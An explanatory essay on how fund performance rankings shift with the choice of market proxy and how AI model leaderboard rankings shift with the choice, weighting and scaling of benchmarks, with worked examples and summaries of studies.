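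They did not think they had refuted Roll. They cited Richard Green's 1986 work and warned that switching between two very similar proxies can easily reverse performance ranks. Their result covers only 130 funds, and other portfolios could behave differently.

The length of the record is the most likely reason the same funds produced such different results. In Lehmann and Modest's figures, switching from the value-weighted to the equal-weighted index raised the average alpha by about 0.1 percentage points a month in 1968–72 and lowered it by almost 0.4 points in 1978–82. If the effects on individual funds also changed direction, much of the reordering would cancel out over fifteen years. Neither study tested this explanation.

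The option term looks less important, because the estimates with one option and with three were almost perfectly correlated. Glosten and Jagannathan's indices were not more alike, either. Their equal-weighted index also included companies on the American Stock Exchange, which were generally smaller, and that should have widened the gap between the two. The remaining possibility is that outliers or errors distorted the earlier rank correlations.

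### Several factors in place of one index

Analysts can also judge a fund without a market index. Under Stephen Ross's 1976 arbitrage pricing theory, several common influences, called factors, drive share returns, and a fund's normal return depends on its exposure to each. This approach might remove the need for an arbitrary choice of benchmark.

But the theory does not identify the factors, so Lehmann and Modest had to extract them from daily share returns. They looked for groups of shares that moved together, built a portfolio to track each factor, and fitted every fund's returns to all the portfolios at once. The intercept is again the fund's alpha. Their standard version used 750 shares and extracted five factors by maximum likelihood, a method that allows some shares to be noisier than others. They then varied one choice at a time.

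| Change from the standard version | Rank correlation, 1968–72 | 1973–77 | 1978–82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, which treats all shares as equally noisy | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Instrumental variables, a cheaper shortcut | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 30 shares | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 250 shares | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ten factors | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Going from ten factors to fifteen changed the rankings even less, with rank correlations of about 0.98. Economists at the time were arguing about the number of factors, and Lehmann and Modest thought some would have expected it to matter a lot. Few would have worried as much about the estimation method, which researchers often chose to save computer time.

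The results for the number of shares are the most convincing. Earlier tests of the theory had used only 30 to 60 shares, and a typical fund moved between 18 and 28 places when Lehmann and Modest used 30 instead of 750. The results for estimation methods raise the same doubt as before. In 1973–77, alphas from instrumental variables had an ordinary correlation of 0.99 with the standard ones, but a rank correlation of only 0.52. Doubling the number of factors didn't produce nearly as large a gap between the two correlations in any period, although that comparison started from the same standard alphas.

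Fund rankings under the value-weighted index and the standard factor portfolios had rank correlations of 0.72, 0.71 and 0.84. Nearly every fund also looked bad against the factor portfolios, with average alphas of −4.8, −6.1 and −1.5 percent a year. Lehmann and Modest could not explain alphas that low. They suggested, among other things, that the factor portfolios might contain an error, since the value-weighted index, which has no manager, also had a significantly negative alpha against them.

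### Property funds

Lehmann and Modest contrast their findings with Stambaugh's, which hardly changed when he added assets other than shares to the market proxy. However, Stambaugh was testing the CAPM, not ranking funds.

Property gives a more direct comparison, because investors disagree about whether a property fund should be measured against an index of shares or one that includes buildings. Liu, Hartzell and colleagues (1990), in *The Composition of the Market Portfolio and Real Estate Investment Performance*, found that leaving assets out of the market proxy distorts measured performance and accounts for some of property's apparent success. They still concluded that ranking the investments was not meaningless.

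Benefield and colleagues studied real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own property and have tradable shares. Earlier studies had found that these trusts ranked the same against the S&P 500 as against proxies containing real estate, but they used rather obscure indices and their data ended before a major change in US tax law in 1986. Benefield and colleagues used common indices and later data, and found that the rankings were still insensitive to the proxy in every comparison. They got the same result with multi-factor models where they could use them.

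### Which differences between funds matter

The formula for alpha suggests why property trusts kept their places when some mutual funds may not have. When an analyst replaces an old proxy with a new one,

change in a fund's alpha = (beta on the old proxy × the old proxy's excess return) − (beta on the new proxy × the new proxy's excess return)

Two funds swap places only if changing the index favours the lower-ranked fund by more than the original gap between their alphas. Suppose Fund A has an alpha of 2 percent and Fund B has 1 percent. If a new index takes 3 percentage points off A and 1 off B, A falls to −1 percent and B leads with zero.

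Property trusts all own much the same kind of asset, so a new index probably changes their alphas by similar amounts. Mutual funds are more varied. Some specialise in small, fast-growing companies and others in large, established ones, and the equal-weighted index gives small companies more weight than the value-weighted index does.

The variety of the funds cannot be the whole explanation, since Glosten and Jagannathan found stable ranks among the same mutual funds. For rankings to change, the two indices must also have earned sufficiently different risk-adjusted returns over the period. The choice of index is more likely to reorder funds over five years in which small companies soar or slump than over a long period in which good and bad spells offset each other.

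More recent studies of funds mostly change the whole method of adjusting for risk, not just the index. Garyn-Tal and Lauterbach (2011) examined over 1,000 unspecialised US funds from 2001 to 2009. A fund's alpha, its rank and its classification as good or poor all depended strongly on the regression used, and differed substantially even between fairly similar regressions. This is the best support from recent data for the claim that rankings are fragile, but it concerns the choice of regression model more than the choice of market proxy.

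Two other studies examine the size of measured performance, not ranks. *Benchmarking Money Manager Performance* compares two procedures that look interchangeable. Their results differed by more than 2.5 percentage points for 43 percent of portfolios, and by more than 5 points for 44 percent in the volatile years from 1998 to 2000. *On Luck Versus Skill in Fund Performance* (2015) matches each US share fund with an index of its own style, such as small companies with low prices relative to their assets. Standard multifactor models attributed more of the funds' unusual results to chance than these matched indices did. If such differences are about the same for every fund, they leave the ranking intact, as the 3-point fall in Glosten and Jagannathan's study mostly did.

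Borrowing can also change a fund's rank, because a fund that borrows to double its holdings roughly doubles its alpha, whether or not its manager has any more skill. Some economists therefore prefer to divide alpha by the part of the fund's risk that the market does not explain. Lehmann and Modest suspected in their working paper that this ratio would give results similar to alpha's.

### What to expect of another index

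This evidence can help us guess where any new index, of funds or of anything else, will be fragile. Changing the index is likely to alter absolute verdicts before it alters the order, as it did for the 43 funds that were worth having by one index and not by the other. The order is most likely to change when the entries differ in the same way as the indices. For example, two indices that give small companies different weights will rearrange a list that mixes small-company and large-company funds, but may not change the order of a list of property trusts.

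Funds should also change rank more in the crowded middle than at the ends. Measured against Glosten and Jagannathan's value-weighted index, the middle 26 funds lay within about 1.2 percentage points of one another, while the top 13 ranged from 3.2 to 10.1 percent. Templeton Growth could lose 2.5 points and still rank first. A rank correlation of 0.96 does not guarantee that a leader with a narrower margin would stay first, because a typical shift of 11 places is enough to take a fund out of the top ten.

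## When can another test suite reverse two AI models?

Changing the test suite changes how much each benchmark counts towards the average, but not any model's score on a given benchmark. This makes the conditions for a reversal simpler than they are for funds, at least when the index is a weighted average with no negative weights. One model can overtake another if it scores higher on at least one of the available benchmarks, though it is harder for a model to rank first overall.

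### Four models and three benchmarks

Suppose four models have taken three tests, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 58 |
| C | 55 | 58 | 49 |
| D | 68 | 66 | 53 |

A is best on the coding benchmark and B on the other two. D comes second and C last on every benchmark. The next table shows each model's average score on each of five suites, with equal weight on every test in a suite.

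| Suite | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics, knowledge | 63.3 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 62.3 | B, A, D, C |
| Coding, mathematics | 70.0 | 67.5 | 56.5 | 67.0 | A, B, D, C |
| Coding, knowledge | 65.0 | 59.0 | 52.0 | 60.5 | A, D, B, C |
| Mathematics, knowledge | 55.0 | 66.5 | 53.5 | 59.5 | B, D, A, C |
| Two coding tests, mathematics, knowledge | 67.5 | 63.3 | 54.3 | 63.8 | A, D, B, C |

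B leads A by one point on the full suite. Dropping the knowledge test puts A ahead by 2.5 points. Adding a second coding test, on which every model repeats its score from the first, puts A ahead by more than four points.

Dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Adding the second coding test raises the total weight on coding from a third to a half. Choosing tests is therefore one way to choose weights, so the same algebra applies to both.

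### Overtaking one rival

If c, m and k are the weights on coding, mathematics and knowledge, then

A's index − B's index = 20c − 15m − 8k

A leads by 20 points when all the weight is on coding, and B leads by 15 when it is all on mathematics. In general, two models can change places exactly when each beats the other on at least one benchmark. If B beats A on some benchmark, an index made only of that benchmark ranks B higher. If B beats A on none, A scores at least as high on every benchmark, so no set of non-negative weights can put B ahead. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) proves this result for indices that rank countries.

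A, B and D all dominate C, so C ranks last in every row of the table and would rank last under any other weights.

This protection depends on how accurate the scores are. A beats C on knowledge by one point, but if that test has 1,000 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 1.6 points. C may therefore be the better model on knowledge, and if it is, an index that gives knowledge enough weight would rank C above A.

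Dominance also holds only for a given pool of tests. C ranked last under every weighting of the old tests. Suppose somebody adds a translation test on which C scores 90 and the other three models score 50. With equal weights on the four tests, C ranks first with an average of 63.0, ahead of B at 60.8, A at 60.0 and D at 59.3.

In an equally weighted suite, a model that leads by some average margin over n tests falls behind if its rival wins a new test by more than n times that margin. B leads A by an average of one point over three tests, so A would overtake B by winning a fourth test by more than three points. If B had the same average lead over nine tests, A would have to win the tenth by more than nine points. Removing a test reverses the ranking if the leader's margin on that test is larger than its combined lead over all the tests. B wins the knowledge test by eight points but has a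 combined lead of only three, so it falls behind A when that test is removed.

### How often one model dominates another

Dominance is common when benchmarks rank models in much the same order. With only two benchmarks and no ties, Foster and colleagues showed that

share of pairs that cannot change places = (1 + Kendall's tau between the two benchmarks) ÷ 2

If the benchmarks are unrelated, tau is zero and half of all pairs are safe. With more than two benchmarks, the lowest tau between any two of them sets an upper limit on the share of safe pairs. In the example, coding and mathematics have a tau of zero, so at most half of the six pairs can be safe. Only the three pairs that include C are.

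The share of pairs that different weights can reverse varies widely within the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations averages countries' scores for health, education and income. In the 2004 data, 69.8 percent of all pairs among 177 countries kept their order under any weights, but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten highest-ranked countries did. Norway scores higher than a very poor country on all three measures, while the top countries have similar scores and different strengths.

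How much the measures disagree matters more than how many there are. Foster and colleagues examined an environmental index in which 47.4 percent of pairs were safe when they grouped the data into two variables, but only 1.5 percent were safe when they used ten. The share fell because the ten variables disagreed in ways that the grouped scores had hidden. Adding copies of existing variables would not have changed the share, provided that the copies shared the original's weight.

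Two benchmarks can rank models similarly across a whole AI leaderboard but differently within a smaller group. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a rank correlation of about 0.5. Among 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Model size explains much of this difference, since larger models generally do better on both tests. A long list that mixes large and small models can therefore make benchmarks look more interchangeable than they are for someone choosing among similar models.

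Changing the weights in *StoreBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents run a store, reverses the order of two models. With the original weights of 0.7 for business results, 0.2 for reliability and 0.1 for continuity, Gemini 3.8 Flash led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 0.619 to 0.608. The top four models kept their places.

Component scores estimated from the published totals put Gemini ahead by about 0.04 on business results and GPT ahead by about 0.08 on reliability. This was the only pair of neighbours in the ranking in which each model led on one of these two components, which together have nine-tenths of the weight. That explains why this pair changed order and the top four did not.

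### How far the weights must move

A possible reversal may require weights that nobody would choose. Foster and colleagues measured this by starting from the original weights and moving towards an index made only of the benchmark that most favours the lower-ranked model. The share of that distance needed to produce a tie is

leader's margin ÷ (leader's margin + rival's largest advantage on any benchmark)

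B leads A by 1 point under equal weights, and A's largest advantage is 20 points, on coding. A draws level when the weights move 1/21, or about 5 percent, of the way from equal weights to coding alone. That raises coding's weight only from 0.333 to about 0.365, with the other two tests weighted equally. B leads D by 2 points, and D's largest advantage over B is 8 points, also on coding, so the weights must move 20 percent of the way, which raises coding's weight to 0.467.

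The size of a lead on the overall index is a poor guide to whether another test suite could reverse it. In the 2004 Human Development Index, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead of Sweden on health, education and income, so no weighting of the three could reverse their order. Canada was well ahead of Ireland on health, and shifting the weights 14 percent of the way towards a health-only index would have erased Ireland's lead.

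For *StoreBench*, moving about 0.11 of the weight from business results to reliability would make Gemini and GPT tie. The alternative weighting moved 0.20. Whether a shift of that size is reasonable depends on what a store owner wants, which the scores don't measure.

### The share of all weightings

Another way to judge a lead is to ask how many of the possible weightings preserve it. Three weights that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents an index made of a single test. A and B tie along a straight line across this triangle. Starting from the coding corner, the line meets the edge towards mathematics 20/35 of the way along, because A is 20 points ahead at one end and 15 behind at the other. It meets the edge towards knowledge 20/28 of the way along. The piece that contains the coding corner therefore has

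20/35 × 20/28 = 400/980, or about 41 percent

of the triangle's area. A beats B in 41 percent of weightings and B beats A in the other 59 percent.

People who agree on how to order the tests by importance may agree on the leading model even if they disagree about the exact weights. A beats B in 99 percent of the weightings that give coding the largest weight of the three tests. If mathematics counts at least as much as knowledge, and knowledge at least as much as coding, B wins under every weighting, apart from a possible tie. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) describes a similar effect in a ranking of countries by AI development. Random weights changed that ranking less when they kept the original index's order of importance.

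The 41 percent is the share of the triangle in which A wins, not the probability that A is the better model. The calculation counts every point equally, including indices with almost no weight on mathematics. The result also depends on how the tests are listed. If coding is listed as two tests with identical scores, and an analyst draws weights for all four tests uniformly at random, A wins about 70 percent of the time, even though the models and the abilities tested are the same.

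### Which models can come first

D can overtake either A or B, but never both at once. A user who tossed a coin to send each question to A or B would score, on average, 70 on coding, 67.5 on mathematics and 54 on knowledge. D scores lower on all three, with 68, 66 and 53.

Under any weights, the mixture's index is halfway between A's and B's, so at least one of those two models scores at least as high as the mixture. D scores lower than the mixture, so it never comes first. It gets closest to the lead, about 1.3 points behind, with a weight of 2/7 on coding, 5/7 on knowledge and none on mathematics. D still comes second in about three-quarters of all weightings.

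A model can come first, at least jointly, under some weighting of the benchmarks unless a mixture of its rivals beats it on every benchmark. The mixture can combine any number of rivals in any proportions. Suppose each model is plotted as a point, with one axis per benchmark. If no mixture lies above a given model on every axis, a plane can pass through that model's point with all its rivals on or below the plane. The tilt of the plane gives the weights under which the model comes first.

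Researchers in multi-objective optimisation call options like D unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) explains that no weighted sum selects such options, even though no other single option dominates them. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves that the weights under which a given option leads form a single region without gaps or dents. So if A leads under two sets of weights, it also leads under every blend of the two.

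A model can lead an equally weighted index without winning any benchmark. If D scored 72, 69 and 55, it would still be second on all three tests, but its average of 65.3 would beat B's 64.3. Ranks alone therefore don't determine whether a model can lead a weighted average. In a real case from Sha and Zhao, the model at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard under equal weights was 441st on MATH.

Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, searched for the best rank each country could reach in the OECD's Better Life Index, which lets website visitors choose weights for eleven aspects of life. Of the 36 countries, 19 could rank first. Eleven aspects can have at most eleven outright winners, so at least eight of these countries could rank first without winning any aspect outright. The other 17 could not rank first under any weights.

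D cannot come first because the scores are averaged. If models were instead ordered by their worst rank on any benchmark, D would win, because it is never lower than second. A and B each come third somewhere, and C is always fourth. This rule favors a model with no weak subject, while in a weighted average a large win on one test can make up for losses on others.

### Changing the scale of a benchmark

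Rescaling a test's scores changes its effective weight in the index, even if the stated weights stay the same. If the index builder doubles every coding score before averaging, A's 20-point lead over B on coding becomes 40 points, just as if coding's weight had doubled relative to the others. Adding the same number of points to every model's coding score doesn't change the order, because it raises every model's index by the same amount.

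Rescaling benchmark scores can change a ranking, though it often looks like a routine step. One common method stretches each benchmark so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. In the example, coding scores range over 25 points, mathematics scores over 17 and knowledge scores over only 9, so this method stretches the knowledge scores most. When the stretched scores are weighted equally, B leads with an average of 73.3, D is second with 47.8 and A falls to third with 41.0. The original scores give the same order if they are weighted 19 percent on coding, 28 percent on mathematics and 53 percent on knowledge, the test that separates the models least.

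Averaging the scores without rescaling them can also favor some tests, because a percentage point may be easier to gain on one test than on another. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that progress on the easier test counts for more in the average, and that a difference in scale can let one task dominate the result.

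Zhang and Hardt also changed the scale by replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This brings all scores closer to what guessing would earn and shrinks the gaps between models, but it doesn't change which model is better at the task. The Open LLM Leaderboard's order still changed considerably when they did this to some of its tests. In the example, A leads B on the suite of coding and mathematics because its 20-point advantage on coding exceeds B's 15-point advantage on mathematics. Randomizing more than a quarter of the coding answers would shrink A's coding advantage to less than 15 points, and B would lead.

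An index that includes a test scored in ratings instead of percentages has to choose a scale for converting them. Artificial Analysis divides AA-Briefcase ratings by 2,000, so a gap of 100 rating points counts as much as five percentage points on a test with the same weight. Dividing by 1,000 would leave the published weight unchanged but make the same gap count as much as ten percentage points, except where ratings reach the limits of the scale.

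Rescaling the scores cannot undo dominance, as long as a higher original score always becomes a higher new score. A stays ahead of C even if the builder takes logarithms of the coding scores or squares the knowledge scores. Rescaling and explicit weights can reverse the same pairs.

### Tests that measure the same ability

The second coding test in the example added no information, since every model repeated its score from the first. It changed the leader because equal weighting gave coding half the index instead of a third. If the two coding tests had shared that third equally, every model's index would have stayed the same. Weighting each test equally is therefore different from weighting each ability equally, and a suite with several tests of one ability favours the models that are good at it.

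Some real benchmarks nearly duplicate each other, though exact duplicates are rare. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.96 between BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects. They argue that the leaderboard counts one kind of ability twice by averaging both tests with equal weight. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth, even though the new ranking ordered most pairs of models the same way as the old one (Kendall's tau of 0.946).

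This also means that a near-duplicate cannot be treated as an exact copy. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the results partly by reducing the weight on the shared ability, and may also have changed them by removing whatever MMLU-Pro measures that BBH does not. A correlation across thousands of models cannot separate these two effects for the few at the top.

It can be hard to decide whether two tests are duplicates. In the four-model example, the mathematics and knowledge tests both rank the models B, D, A, C. This could mean that they measure the same ability, or that they measure different abilities on which these four models happen to rank in the same order. If they measure the same ability, weighting the three tests equally gives that ability two-thirds of the index. An analyst might then combine mathematics and knowledge into one category with the same weight as coding, and A would lead with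 67.5, as it does when a second coding test is added. If they measure different abilities, the original equal weights may be more reasonable, and B leads.

Having more measures of one kind than another does not always affect a ranking much. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use software tools in long financial tasks, averages nine measures. An AI judge produces six of them, so it has two-thirds of the weight. Giving the judge and the three calculated measures equal weight left the top three models unchanged. Kendall's tau was at least 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs among the 13 models changed order. The change in weights evidently had little effect because the two kinds of measure ranked nearly every pair in the same order.

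### Two different mechanisms

A new market proxy changes each fund's risk adjustment, so every alpha has to be recalculated. But model A's coding score stays at 80 in every suite that includes the coding test, and only its weight in the average changes.

The algebra is still closely similar. In the formula that calculates a fund's alpha from its assets' alphas, the fund's holdings correspond to a model's scores, and the assets' alphas, which depend on the proxy, correspond to the benchmark weights. But an asset's alpha can be negative, while an ordinary index never lowers a model's score for a correct answer. Holdings also have to add up to 100 percent, so a fund with more stocks must have less of something else. A model's scores have no fixed total, so one model can be better than another at everything.

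A model that does at least as well as another on every test cannot rank below it on a capability index with non-negative weights. Funds ranked on alpha have no such guarantee, since the market timer described earlier never earned less than the market but still ranked below it.

This makes an AI ranking much harder to manipulate than a ranking of funds, which the right proxy can put in almost any order. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, but C must be last and D cannot be first, which leaves four orders. All four appear in the table of suites. An index builder can put either A or B first but cannot promote C without finding a new test.

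Roll objected that funds have winners and losers only when the proxy is inefficient. This objection has no good equivalent for AI models, because no ordinary test suite makes them all tie. Weights can make A and B tie, but no non-negative weights can make C tie with a model that beats it on every test. All the models would tie on a suite so easy that they all score 100, or so hard that they all score zero, but only because the tests would no longer measure any difference between them. A gap between two models on a capability index is therefore not evidence that the suite is faulty, and there is no ideal suite that would make the gap disappear.

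Reversals may also be rare, even where they are possible. Lehmann and Modest note that Roll himself found in 1979 that three market proxies gave nearly identical performance measures for randomly selected portfolios. Different test suites could likewise give nearly identical results for AI models whose scores rise and fall together across most tests.

Roll's logic carries over only in part, to pairs like A and B in which each model is better at something. To rank them, someone has to decide how many points of mathematics or knowledge make up for a point of coding.

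## How often do AI rankings change when the tests change?

In the largest study so far, trimming a test suite reversed the order of 3 to 12 percent of model pairs and often changed the leader. Moving to a different kind of suite can reverse a third of pairs. Most studies report the agreement between two rankings as Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, the share of pairs reversed is (1 − tau) ÷ 2, so a tau of 0.9 means 5 percent of pairs change order.

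### Six benchmarks and 4,576 models

Sha and Zhao left every model's six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard unchanged and recomputed the ranking on smaller test suites. IFEval, in the table below, tests whether models follow instructions.

| Suite | Tau with the full six | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Without MMLU-Pro | 0.946 | 2.7% |
| Without IFEval | 0.83 | 8.5% |
| IFEval, MATH and MuSR only | 0.837 | 8.2% |
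| Closest suite of four (IFEval, BBH, MATH, MMLU-Pro) | 0.943 | 2.9% |
| Least similar suite of four | 0.764 | 11.8% |

Removing MMLU-Pro, which nearly duplicates BBH, changes the overall ranking little, and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. But a version of Qwen2.5-72B takes first place. Roll similarly warned that highly correlated market proxies could still lead to different conclusions. Although 1,477 models move by more than 100 places, 100 places is only about 2 percent of the list.

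The four-benchmark suite that best reproduces the full ranking keeps both near-duplicates. The full index counts their shared ability twice, so a smaller suite has to do the same to match it. Agreement with the full suite therefore shows that a smaller suite has similar effective weights, but is little help in judging whether it is a better choice of tests. Sha and Zhao picked the benchmarks in the suite of three for their independence. When that suite replaces the full six, only five of the original top ten models stay in the top ten.

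They also drew 10,000 random sets of weights, varying how close the weights stayed to equal. The middle column below shows the average share of the total weight that moves away from an equal split. This share depends on how the weights are drawn, not on the leaderboard's data.

| Random weights | Weight moved | Leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 11% | 12% |
| Fairly close to equal | 16% | 19% |
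| Every weighting equally likely | 33% | 38% |
| Mostly on one or two benchmarks | 67% | 63% |

The chance that a new model takes first place is roughly equal to the share of the index's weight that moves from some tests to others. When every weighting was equally likely, 23 models ranked first at least once.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Their figures don't settle this, because they report tau for the smaller suites but changes in the top-ranked model for the random weights. Dropping two of six benchmarks also moves a third of the weight, as much as a fully random weighting does on average.

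It is unclear how many of these leader changes would matter to a user. The study's benchmarks together include more than 8,400 evaluations of only about 700 model families, so many entries are variants of one another. Two nearly identical variants can swap first place on a tiny difference in score. Sha and Zhao give no score margins for the leader changes and do not say how many families the 23 leaders came from. The old leader fell only three places without MMLU-Pro, which suggests that the top models were close, but we can't tell how close.

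### An effective dimensionality of 1.7

To measure how much the six benchmarks overlap, Sha and Zhao look for the independent directions in which models' scores vary. One direction might run from models that are bad at everything to models that are good at everything, and another from models that are better at mathematics to models that are better at following instructions. If λ₁ to λ₆ are the shares of the total variation along the six directions, then

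effective dimensionality = 1 ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₆²)

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if it is spread evenly over six. On the leaderboard, the first direction accounts for 75.6 percent of the variation, and the result is 1.66. The six benchmarks therefore separate these models about as well as two unrelated benchmarks would. Sha and Zhao recommend the measure as a quick check for redundancy, but warn against reading it as a count of abilities.

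Removing IFEval changes the figure by 0.30, while removing MMLU-Pro changes it by less than 0.02. The ranking in the first table also changes much more without IFEval.

A low figure means a stable ranking for most pairs of models, since a model that is far ahead along the main direction usually stays ahead when the tests change. But the top models are all far along that direction, so the remaining quarter of the variation has more influence on which of them comes first.

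The benchmarks also disagree most about the weakest models and almost as much about the strongest, which are the ones most people want to compare. Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and recalculated the figure for 500 at a time. It was 2.65 for the weakest models, fell to 1.40 for those in the upper middle, and rose again to 2.52 for the strongest. They suggest that it rises for the strongest models because developers train them in more varied ways, some for reasoning and others for following instructions.

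### How well one index can follow two benchmarks

When two benchmarks disagree, no single index can agree closely with both. Sha and Zhao give the exact limit. If the scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, then for any weighted sum of the two,

the lower of its correlations with the two benchmarks ≤ √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

The proof treats each list of scores as a vector, shifted to have mean 0 and scaled to length 1, so the correlation between two lists is the inner product of their vectors. The index's correlations with the two benchmarks therefore add up to its inner product with the sum of the benchmark vectors. This total cannot exceed the length of that sum, √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the benchmarks. The lower of the index's two correlations is at most half the total, so it cannot exceed √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2).

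Weighting the two standardised benchmarks equally reaches the limit, because it puts the index exactly halfway between the two arrows. The proof applies however the index is built, so adding more benchmarks or using a cleverer formula cannot beat the limit.

A single index can have a correlation of up to 0.99 with both BBH and MMLU-Pro, because the two tests have a correlation of 0.96 with each other. For MATH and MuSR, the limit is 0.87 across the whole leaderboard but only 0.42 among the 188 mostly well-known models, where the two tests have a correlation of −0.64.

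Sha and Zhao state the theorem for Pearson correlations but apply it to Spearman correlations. The ceiling still holds, because Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation between two lists of ranks, and the same proof works with ranks in place of scores. However, equal weights may no longer reach the ceiling, since averaging two sets of scores does not always give the best compromise between their rankings. The most any index could achieve is therefore 0.42, and a real one may do worse.

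### How agreement depends on the models

Researchers often check a new benchmark by comparing how it and an established one rank models, a practice called benchmark-agreement testing. The result can depend heavily on which models are compared. Even within the group of 188 models, the correlation between MATH and MuSR is −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that set a model's size) and −0.30 for larger ones.

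Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is its general ability plus a separate strength or weakness on that benchmark. In a long list of models, general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points and the separate part has one of 5 points. The correlation between the benchmarks is then

15² ÷ (15² + 5²) = 0.9

Now suppose a buyer considers only models of similar overall quality, whose general ability has a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation falls to 25/50, or 0.5, although the benchmarks are the same. If scores follow a bell curve, the two benchmarks rank 33 percent of pairs of models in opposite orders, up from 14 percent.

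This effect can shrink a correlation but cannot make it negative, so something else must explain the negative correlation between MATH and MuSR among the 188 models. Sha and Zhao adjusted for model size, and the correlation was still −0.63. They suspect the cause is differences in training or the way this group of models was selected.

Some pairs of benchmarks agree in every group of models tested. Sha and Zhao found correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 between BBH and MMLU-Pro across seven groups. The correlation was lowest for models with at least 30 billion parameters.

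### Questions about different subjects

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares models on particular kinds of question drawn from 54 benchmarks. A language model labels each question in the combined collection, called BenchHub, by subject, required skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. In a check, 87 percent of the subject labels were correct.

The study tested 15 open models on about 33,000 English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5 percent) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.41, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The typical model's best and worst ranks across the study's six subjects were five places apart.

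These figures show disagreement among the parts of a test suite, such as art and sports questions, which few people would use alone to judge a general-purpose model. General suites combine these parts in different proportions. Questions on humanities and social science make up 25.5 percent of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, but more than half of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. To see whether such differences matter, the researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions in four mixtures, one of which matched Chatbot Arena's subject proportions. A model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points on average across the four mixtures. In 53 percent of comparisons between two mixtures, a model's typical rank differed by more than chance would explain, although the leaderboard's overall structure could stay the same.

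Models with similar overall scores often had different strengths. Among pairs of models within five points of each other overall, the median gap was 1.2 points, but the same pairs typically differed by 4.7 points within a subject.

An index tailored to one use can therefore rank a different model first. For a legal chatbot, the researchers kept only questions that involved law, reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B then took first place, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B fell from first to second. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the same two models came first and second on both the tailored and the general index. A buyer who shortlisted the general index's top two models for the legal chatbot would still have included the model that ranked first on the tailored index.

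### Sampling noise that looks like a reversal

Some reversals happen only because each benchmark contains a limited number of questions. Suppose one model would answer 61 percent of all possible questions correctly and another 59 percent. On a test of 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between them has one of about 3.1 points. The weaker model then comes out ahead 26 percent of the time. If both models take two tests of this size drawn from the same pool, their order differs between the tests 38 percent of the time. With a true gap of 10 points, the order would differ only about once in 800 attempts.

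The error in comparing two models is usually smaller when both answer the same questions, since they tend to get the same ones wrong. But it can still be large in categories with few questions. Sha and Zhao compared pairs of AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks taken from several projects. In 32 percent of pairs, the agent with the lower overall rank did better on at least one project. On the astropy project, the agent ranked second overall solved 54.5 percent of tasks, while the one ranked third solved 77.3 percent.

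That gap of 23 points could be luck. The two percentages match 12 and 17 successes out of 22 tasks. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the third-ranked agent solved the same 12 tasks and five more. Even then, if neither agent were better, all five disagreements would favour the same agent one time in 16, which is too often for the gap to be strong evidence. Anyone who searches through several projects and many pairs of agents will find some gaps like this by luck.

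Reweighting leaves the scores themselves unchanged, so it adds no new noise, but it can magnify the noise already in them. When analysts give a benchmark more weight, any lucky advantage a model had on it also counts for more.

### New questions and new suites

The best way to separate noise from a real reversal is to test the same models again on fresh questions of the same kind. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) did this for typed decision models, which choose among answers that an application supplies and assign a probability to each. An application might use one to sort customers' messages into sixty categories.

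Their main suite contains five datasets in twelve languages. The table compares its ranking of ten models with rankings from other tests.

| Compared with the main suite | Tau | Pairs reversed, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from four of the same datasets | 0.91 | 2 |
| Sorting requests in African languages | 0.64 | 8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.64 | 8 |
| Rating toxic text | 0.33 | 15 |

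Two pairs of models switched order when the questions were new, while between 8 and 15 pairs switched under other test suites. Noise from the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes between suites.

Šuppa and Kopčan read the first row differently, concluding that new languages reorder models much less than new suites do. But the old and new questions were in the same twelve languages, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of new languages. Their other results suggest that language can matter a lot. On Belebele, a reading test available in more than 100 languages, Microsoft's Decision-1 ranks first in English. Another model beats it by a statistically significant margin in 37 of 105 other languages, and Decision-1 ranks seventh in Burmese.

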